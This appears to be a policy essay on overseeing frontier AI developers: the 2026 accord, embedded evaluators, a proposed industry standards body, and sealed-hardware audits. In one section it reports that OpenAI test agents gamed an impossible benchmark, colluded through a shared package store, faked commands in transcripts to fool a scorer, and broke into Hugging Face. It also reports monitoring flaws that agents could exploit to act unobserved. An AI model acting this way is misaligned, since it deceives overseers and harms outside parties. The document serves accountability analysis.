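The government is also a large customer. A memorandum of 6 June 2026 allows it to end contracts with technology suppliers that repeatedly act against the administration's policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. If officials treated the accord as part of that policy, a company that ignored it could quickly lose government business without a court ruling that it had broken the law. But a company could also lose a contract for reasons unrelated to safety. Cato worries about this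 kind of discretion and cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a warning. It asks who decides whether controls are robust, whether a good audit protects a company from legal action, and whether the government might use export controls as a punishment.

Courts could also give the accord force through negligence suits. In deciding whether a developer took reasonable care, a court may look at what other companies in the industry do. If most frontier developers hire outside auditors, one that doesn't might have trouble defending itself, whether or not it signed the accord. Cato thinks the accord could become a legal standard this way, but only after lawsuits that might take years.

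Congress could also write the four layers into law. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A statute could set minimum rules for auditors' independence, access and reports. It could also bind companies that did not sign, which none of the other routes does reliably.

### Empty or usefully flexible?

AI Central considers the 308-word accord nearly worthless. It says every signatory already does what the four layers require, and notes that the companies publicly demanded stronger measures in the same month. It also warns that Congress may later copy the four layers, which would give the largest developers an advantage over smaller ones, a concern it had raised two weeks earlier. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told NEPM that only robust liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could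 reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the recent hacking incidents.

His colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord struck a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including in safety. Cato likes that companies can choose auditors without waiting for the government to license them. The National Law Review also argues for flexibility, since a rule that requires companies to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than one that specifies how to build a model.

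AI Central's claim that the companies already do all this is only partly convincing. Developers do commission outside tests of their models, but the accord calls for an auditor to assess whether the company's controls work. A model could pass every safety test while the company's monitoring missed half of what its agents did. If the auditors examine the controls, the accord will add to current practice, at least for companies that have only had their models tested.

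The case for flexibility is strongest for technical methods, which change every few months. Flexibility is a poor reason to leave out the auditor's name, the date of the first report or a duty to publish a summary. Those details do not go out of date when a new model appears, and without them outsiders cannot disprove a company's claim that it has kept its word.

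## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Companies that signed the White House accord must hire an outside auditor, but it doesn't specify what the auditor may see and publish, both of which matter greatly to competitors. If an evaluator can read a developer's confidential records and report only whether the developer kept a promise, rivals can check on each other without seeing each other's secrets. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let evaluators work inside the company, on quite different terms. OpenAI had already admitted a small team that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

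### The Hugging Face investigation

In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task. Each agent had to exploit a known flaw in a program to obtain a secret string of text. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed they could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages.

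*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret strings without exploiting the flaw. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked.

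On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI added the question of whether the test had encouraged the misbehaviour. It first planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice, for six days in all. The team received 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not run it either.

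The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. On the last visit, the team received almost 1,200, selected because the agent had used the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had held back many transcripts, they would have found messages with no matching transcript. Other auditors could also compare two records that should agree, but this method misses anything omitted from both.

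The agents had tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts contained faked steps, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The fakes that the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out more convincing ones. They also had too much text to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and the model made errors that they did not catch for some time. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on that model. The investigators acknowledged that it might have misled them deliberately, although they saw no sign of this.

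The agreement did not cover several questions that a competitor would want answered. The team did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The investigation does little to confirm or refute that allegation. METR had recommended that investigators of such incidents be able to run every model involved and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This team could not run the main model and did not investigate how training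 had produced the behaviour.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the basic terms of the investigation. In return, the investigators could state whether they considered the missing information important. According to one note in the report, OpenAI removed details of how it had trained and used the research model.

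A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. Wijk and colleagues called the investigation an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, because the scope was narrow but the outsiders still learned a lot in six days.

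### A test of OpenAI's monitoring

From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site, and the devices it lent them never left the premises. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored.

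OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and this time the researchers had no independent right to disclose any redactions. The secrecy is easier to justify here than in the Hugging Face case, because a detailed description of a weakness in a monitoring system could help an attacker. OpenAI said it had since repaired all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. They could have confirmed a successful repair in one sentence without helping attackers.

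### Anthropic's agreements

After Amodei called for embedded evaluators in September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The planned work includes evaluating models and attacking them to find their weaknesses.

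On 15 October, Anthropic announced much fuller terms with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing the missing information.

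UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose METR, while banks do not choose their regulators.

The terms were apparently hard to negotiate. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

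METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can dispute. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A favourable report from that level is weaker evidence, since Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

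### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms. Each assessor examines a different part of OpenAI's work:

- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developer. It will check whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it in internal use and whether their reasoning would give it away.
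- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a broader test of the monitoring system.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI runs late in training to see whether a model behaves as intended.
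- Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour.

In September, Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, though OpenAI's announcement promises Transluce access to researchers as well. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This makes it hard for an employee to report a problem quietly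 through Apollo.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak with other employees. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. These concessions matter, but the arrangement is still far from what Altman promised.

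METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

| Arrangement | Access | Funding | Right to publish | Right to redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | Six days on site; transcripts, messages and interviews | No payment; free model use | Report on seven agreed questions | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except basic terms; authors could say if it mattered |
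| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, monitoring test | Code, documents and some staff, under escort | METR takes no payment | Broad summary | OpenAI could redact sensitive information; authors could not independently disclose this |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to internal risk teams, with three exclusions | METR takes no payment | Anthropic has no veto | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow review of one chapter | Unclear | Needs Anthropic's approval | Anthropic can withhold approval |
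| Accenture at Anthropic | Early stage; more limited than METR's | Anthropic pays | More limited than METR's | Unclear |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, data and claims; approved staff | Unclear | Two reports | Confidential evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |
| METR at OpenAI, November agreement | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR takes no payment | Unclear | Unclear |
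| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests, results and staff | Unclear | Nothing about internal-only models | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Unclear |

### Why an auditor needs more than a model's answers

Testing a model through ordinary API access can reveal a danger but is a poor way to rule one out. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 10,000 tasks. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A developer that runs a million tasks should still expect about 100 failures. An evaluator with access to the developer's records could search for failures that had already happened.

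The developer may also change the system after the test. The UK's AI Security Institute could not properly verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own tests confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak it had verified, but outsiders could not check this claim.

The larger problem for an agreement between rivals is that many promises concern a company's conduct. Evaluators cannot learn from a model's answers whether its developer ran a safety test before using the model internally, whether staff ignored an alarm or whether a paused training run really stopped. They need logs, internal messages and interviews. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between assessments that check whether a developer's own tests support its conclusions and assessments that use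 independent methods. A rival would want both, because a company can run a test exactly as promised even if the test is weak.

Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who led the 2020 report on verifiable claims, launched the auditing organisation AVERI in January 2026. Its founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, has 47 co-authors and defines four AI Assurance Levels, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if a developer tries to deceive the auditor. A common scale like this would stop a company from presenting a six-week review as equivalent to a permanent inspection.

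OpenAI's November pilots seem closest to the lower end, since they cover agreed questions for a limited time. METR's position at Anthropic is stronger because its staff can look around and choose what to investigate. It probably still falls short of the top level, because Anthropic runs the systems that hold the evidence and could in principle keep some evidence out of them.

### How independent are the evaluators?

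Accenture has the clearest conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it for its evaluations, and the two have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A damning report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own business. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard. It would also fail a criterion in Anthropic's terms, as described by the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, that evaluators should not, for example, hold shares in the developer or receive funding from it.

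Goodfire's position is less clear. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But Zvi thinks its work for OpenAI looks much like ordinary contract work, and OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer without telling competitors much about them.

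METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it depends less on the companies for money, but it still depends on them for access. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol. Even an evaluator that accepts no payment can worry that a company won't invite it back after a harsh report. Competitors could reduce this pressure by jointly appointing an evaluator for a fixed term, so that no single company could drop it after a bad report.

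Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report. According to Zvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. All three later criticised the November terms, arguing that they make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access during the week he left. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

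If the researchers broke a reasonable rule, OpenAI had grounds to act. But other employees may now fear speaking to evaluators, especially if they are unsure what they may share. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. An agreement could also give employees a written list of what they may discuss and protect them if they follow it.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. A company has good reason to keep out someone about to join a competitor, but it could use the same power to exclude a persistent critic. The company could be required to give a reason for each rejection, and the evaluator could publish how many people were rejected.

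These agreements are voluntary, and laws could set firmer rules. California legislators proposed two bills in 2025. Under SB 813, as introduced, the state would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would have received some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that auditors enrol with the state before carrying out audits that state law requires. Neither bill, as introduced, would have forced a frontier developer to admit an auditor.

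### What a competitor can learn

In February and March 2026, four rival developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' private reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the release of non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The published report includes a statement that no company had removed anything else important to the conclusions. This gave competitors some protection against misleading omissions without showing them the omitted material.

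An evaluator that works for several rivals must also keep each company's secrets from the others. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that its researchers can view transcripts only from models they have permission to access. METR is still an attractive target for thieves, and a successful theft could do more damage the more companies an evaluator serves. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

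METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring and published its review in March. It published its review of OpenAI's system in October. It found new vulnerabilities in both. Each company could learn from the reviews that the other's monitoring had weaknesses, but not whose monitoring was worse, because the tests took place months apart on different systems and OpenAI was expanding its system during the exercise. A fairer comparison would require the same staged attacks on both systems at about the same time, with METR publishing how many each one caught.

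Checking a slowdown would take different evidence, such as when training ended and who used the model afterwards. If both companies accepted the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November, METR could probably find this out at Anthropic without seeing the model's architecture. It could then publish whether Anthropic had kept the promise, with the dates. OpenAI's November agreements would be less useful because, as Zvi notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI could therefore learn more about Anthropic's compliance than Anthropic could about OpenAI's.

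Even with a good report, a competitor cannot confirm that the evaluator saw every relevant record, and often has to accept a summary of the evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. METR had seen some of this material through other work and tried to mark where it affected the conclusions, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out.

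The new agreements have so far produced little that outsiders can judge. METR's *Updates* lists reviews, published on 20 October and 5 November, of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. METR had reviewed Anthropic reports before its staff had offices there, so these reviews don't clearly show what the new access adds. Apollo has promised two reports on OpenAI, including the questions it could not assess, but its four-month pilot will run into 2027.

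## A standards body run by the developers

The evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated their terms separately, so a good report from one can mean far less than a good report from another. A standards body could set the same terms for all of them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create one, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

### From Hassabis's proposal to an industry plan

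The idea comes from *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis published on 14 July 2026 while running Google DeepMind. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

His standards body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from. The developer would voluntarily submit the model for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests about once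 a quarter and eventually write its own secret ones. It could also coordinate a slowdown.

A rule that developers submit a model "up to 30 days" before launch sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could comply by submitting it two days before. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stricter rule.

Developers had a practical reason to want a fixed procedure. In June, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis hoped to have the new body running by the end of the year, with a majority of independent members on its board.

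According to a Bloomberg report cited by Kahn, the White House was at first considering a body under the SEC, the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. That plan stalled. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order had too little support inside the administration. Both explanations may be true. The White House told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved.

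Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. On 24 September, The Information reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

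By 4 December, none of the three appeared to have announced a launch, so SAFA is best regarded as a plan. The details of its name, timetable and functions come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and later articles mostly repeat that account. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August, is now chair of Google DeepMind and intends to spend more time on policy.

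### What SAFA would do

According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents, define how developers' voluntary commitments should work in practice, and set qualifications for auditors.

SAFA might help rivals most by defining the commitments. The White House accord requires controls but sets no pass mark for them. SAFA could specify, for example, how many simulated break-ins a developer's monitoring has to catch. Its incident guidelines could say which events count as incidents and set a reporting deadline, such as 72 hours after an agent leaves its test environment. Rivals could then tell whether a report was late, but they still wouldn't know about incidents that nobody reported.

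The auditor qualifications will probably come too late for the first audits. Companies that signed the accord agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, as CNA reported, so most will have chosen one before SAFA has any criteria. SAFA may then find it awkward to reject an auditor that one of its founders already employs.

By accrediting auditors, the standards body also gives the developers that founded it indirect influence over who may audit them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) instead proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims about AI still depend on tests by developers or firms they select.

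The reported candidates for SAFA's senior positions show how small this field is. Beth Barnes, a possible scientific adviser, runs METR, which would presumably want accreditation. Paul Christiano, another, advises the government's testing centre and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject well, but they would have to stay out of decisions about their own organisations. The companies had reportedly not yet approached some of the people on their list.

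The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members think the government's testing centre has too few resources to examine frontier models thoroughly and want SAFA to add its own tests. It is unclear how the two would divide the work. A developer might have to submit the same model twice, or might use a pass from one to dispute a failure from the other.

The group also hasn't settled who can or must join. 李 reports that the first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, unless their models reach the frontier threshold. Testing before release is especially important for open-weight models because their developers cannot recall them afterwards. But these developers have little reason to accept rules they had no part in writing. Hassabis wanted representatives of the open-source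 community on the board.

### How FINRA gets brokers to obey

American law generally requires a firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA. FINRA writes rules, most of which need the SEC's approval, and its examiners can demand documents and testimony. It can fine or expel a firm and bar an individual broker from the industry. The broker can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. A firm that leaves FINRA generally has to stop serving the public, so it cannot escape a penalty by resigning.

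Even FINRA's power to expel depends on the government. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm in a fast-track proceeding before the SEC could review the decision. The Constitution limits how far a private organisation can exercise government power without supervision. If a law made SAFA's approval a condition of selling AI models, SAFA would need a supervising agency too.

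FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a few million dollars now and then than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but did not use it on any firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, so it is not neutral, but it based its count on public records of complaints and regulatory events.

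An inspector can also miss problems outside its remit. Examiners from FINRA and its predecessor regularly visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage while he ran an enormous fraud through the same firm's investment advisory business. FINRA maintained that it had no jurisdiction over the advisory business. A body that reviews AI models only before release would have a similar gap. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

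### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a relief valve stuck open and its operators misread what was happening. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio. The operators there recovered in time, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island. The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, partly to pass on such lessons. Every organization that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member.

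About every two years, a team of roughly 20 people spends two weeks at each plant. The team includes INPO staff and experienced engineers from other companies. They watch shifts at work, interview staff, check maintenance and compare what they see with INPO's standards. The plant then receives a rating from 1, the best, to 5. The federal regulator can read the reports, but the public cannot. Confidentiality makes it easier for staff to speak openly about their mistakes.

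INPO cannot fine anyone. Its influence comes partly from a private meeting where the industry's chief executives hear how each plant was rated, so an executive with a bad rating has to face colleagues who know about it. It also comes from the operators' jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all, which gave each a strong interest in the worst performer's safety. Even so, years of peer pressure through INPO did little to improve Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. In 1987, the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then severely criticised the management,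 and the company's president and chairman soon left. In Rees's account, INPO's warnings carried more weight because the regulator could shut plants down. Askell and colleagues make the same point when they compare INPO with the chemical industry's scheme.

American reactors ran at under 60% of their capacity in 1980 and have run at about 90% since the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, because well-run plants break down less often. But federal regulation also became stricter after the accident, and better operators bought many plants. Output is also an imperfect measure of safety. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the regulator's had found it.

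Peer inspection would be harder to arrange in AI than in nuclear power. When electric utilities founded INPO, most served separate areas and did not compete for customers, so an engineer who saw how another utility maintained its pumps learned nothing commercially valuable. A Google engineer who inspected OpenAI's training systems might learn things worth billions. SAFA could employ its own inspectors and make them wait before joining a developer, but they would lack some of the current experience that visiting engineers bring to INPO.

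It is also uncertain whether an accident at one AI developer would harm the others as much as a nuclear accident harms other utilities. After Three Mile Island, American utilities stopped ordering new reactors for decades, although rising costs and slower growth in demand also contributed. Four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares, even though its own models had broken into organisations during tests. Investors evidently did not expect those incidents to ruin the industry. A far more harmful accident might change their minds, but until one happens, developers have less reason to be strict with each other.

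### What SAFA could do to a member that breaks a rule

| Question | FINRA | INPO | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do companies join? | The law generally requires it | Their insurer requires it, and the regulator stands behind it | By choice, as far as anyone knows |
| Who inspects? | Its own examiners | Its own staff and engineers from other operators | Outside testers; perhaps also its own staff |
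| Who learns the result? | The public can see most penalties | The operator, other chief executives and the regulator | Undecided or unreported |
| What is the penalty? | Fines, suspension or expulsion | A bad rating, higher premiums and pressure from peers | Unknown |
| What happens to a company that leaves? | It generally has to stop serving the public | It risks losing its insurance and attracting the regulator's attention | Probably bad publicity |

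The last column is mostly empty because, as Stan notes, the companies have not set out any enforcement powers. Expulsion alone would be a weak threat, because a developer expelled from SAFA could keep selling its models without paying the fees or taking the tests.

The members could agree to fines in a contract. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $300 million by skipping a required test and launching a month early, and SAFA would detect this three times out of four. The fine would have to exceed $400 million to remove the incentive. Fines like those Bennett complained about at FINRA would be far too small. SAFA might also struggle to collect so much from an unwilling member, so the companies could deposit the money with a bank in advance. The contract would also need a notice period, perhaps a year, during which the rules still applied to a departing company, so that it couldn't escape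 a fine by resigning the day before a launch.

Customers and insurers could also impose penalties. Large businesses might buy only from members in good standing, and insurers might charge other developers more. If developers jointly owned an insurer, as nuclear operators do, each would have a direct financial interest in its rivals' safety, because all of them would help pay for an accident. The reported plan includes none of these measures.

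A boycott organised by the members themselves would be legally dangerous. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their telephone links to an outside broker without telling him why or giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court held that this violated antitrust law. SAFA would have to follow a fair procedure before punishing anyone, and even that might not protect it if members used the penalty to weaken a competitor.

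The founders will also have leverage over SAFA. If the three paid equal shares, any one of them could take away a third of the budget by leaving. They could also refuse access to their models. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that companies currently grant evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time, and recommend multi-year agreements that combine funding with access, including access to models a company uses only internally, so that the company cannot quietly withdraw either.

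Hassabis's original plan was stronger on this point, because developers would eventually have to pass the tests to reach the American market. According to Kahn, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that even this plan needed independent audits and a clear path from voluntary to mandatory rules. Amodei wanted an agency like the one that regulates American aviation, and he wanted the agency to have the power to block releases from the day it began work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By helping to plan SAFA without government oversight, Anthropic is settling for much less than its chief executive asked for, at least for now.

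### Would the members go easy on themselves?

Developers know how their models fail, employ many of the people who can test them and have the necessary computing power. An industry body can also pay competitive salaries and change a test within weeks, whereas a legislature may need years. David Robinson, a former leader of OpenAI's safety team, said that the time between generations of models is now "measured in weeks", but he was criticising the White House accord, which he called "no substitute for hard law" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026). A law could address both concerns by requiring developers to meet a standard and leaving the details of the tests to a body that can revise them quickly.

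Members also have reason to write rules they already meet. They would pay for the body that judges them, much as banks paid the agencies that gave good ratings to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen and colleagues make this comparison and doubt that a well-chosen board would solve the problem. Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, yet critics worry that the public members' interests can shift over time and lead the board away from the public's priorities.

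They would therefore divide the work. Funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, developers would fund shared testing tools, and institutions that serve the public interest would carry out the evaluations. This would keep developers' engineers involved where their knowledge is most useful without letting them decide what counts as safe. SAFA's founders may not accept this division, because it would take away two functions they reportedly want SAFA to have, defining the commitments and setting auditors' qualifications.

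A lenient standard could do more harm than no standard if customers and officials mistook a pass for proof of safety. Nobody yet has a settled way to measure the dangers of frontier models, and a developer can change a model after it is tested. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a standards body certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model, and that it acknowledge its early results are provisional. SAFA could also publish how many models failed and how often it granted exceptions. If every model from its founders passed, outsiders would have good reason to question how strict the tests were.

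## Testing a partner's model without seeing its secrets

If SAFA tested an OpenAI model through an ordinary API, SAFA's secret questions would reach OpenAI's servers, where the company could read them. The questions might then end up in training data, deliberately or by accident, and spoil the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

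The tester could keep its questions secret by running the model on its own computers, but the owner would then have to hand over the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that some developers restrict access to weights even among their own staff. A contract like the one OpenAI and Anthropic discussed can forbid misuse, but neither side can easily confirm that the other has deleted what it received.

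The tester also needs proof that the model it tested is the one on sale.

### A sealed computer for both sides

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the people who run the machine cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. The chip uses this key to sign an attestation, which is a report on the software it has loaded, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's published certificates.

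The method also relies on cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes, which are short numbers computed from files. Changing one character of a file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its fingerprint.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use these tools to run a test as follows:

1. The tester and a regulator agree on the questions and on the program that will ask and score them.
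2. A new sealed environment starts up and creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a file, but only the environment can decrypt it. The chip signs an attestation that covers both the software and the public key.
3. The model's owner and the tester check the signature. They also compare the software's fingerprint with that of the version they agreed to trust, and send nothing if the two differ.
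4. The owner sends the encrypted model, and the tester sends the encrypted questions and scoring program.
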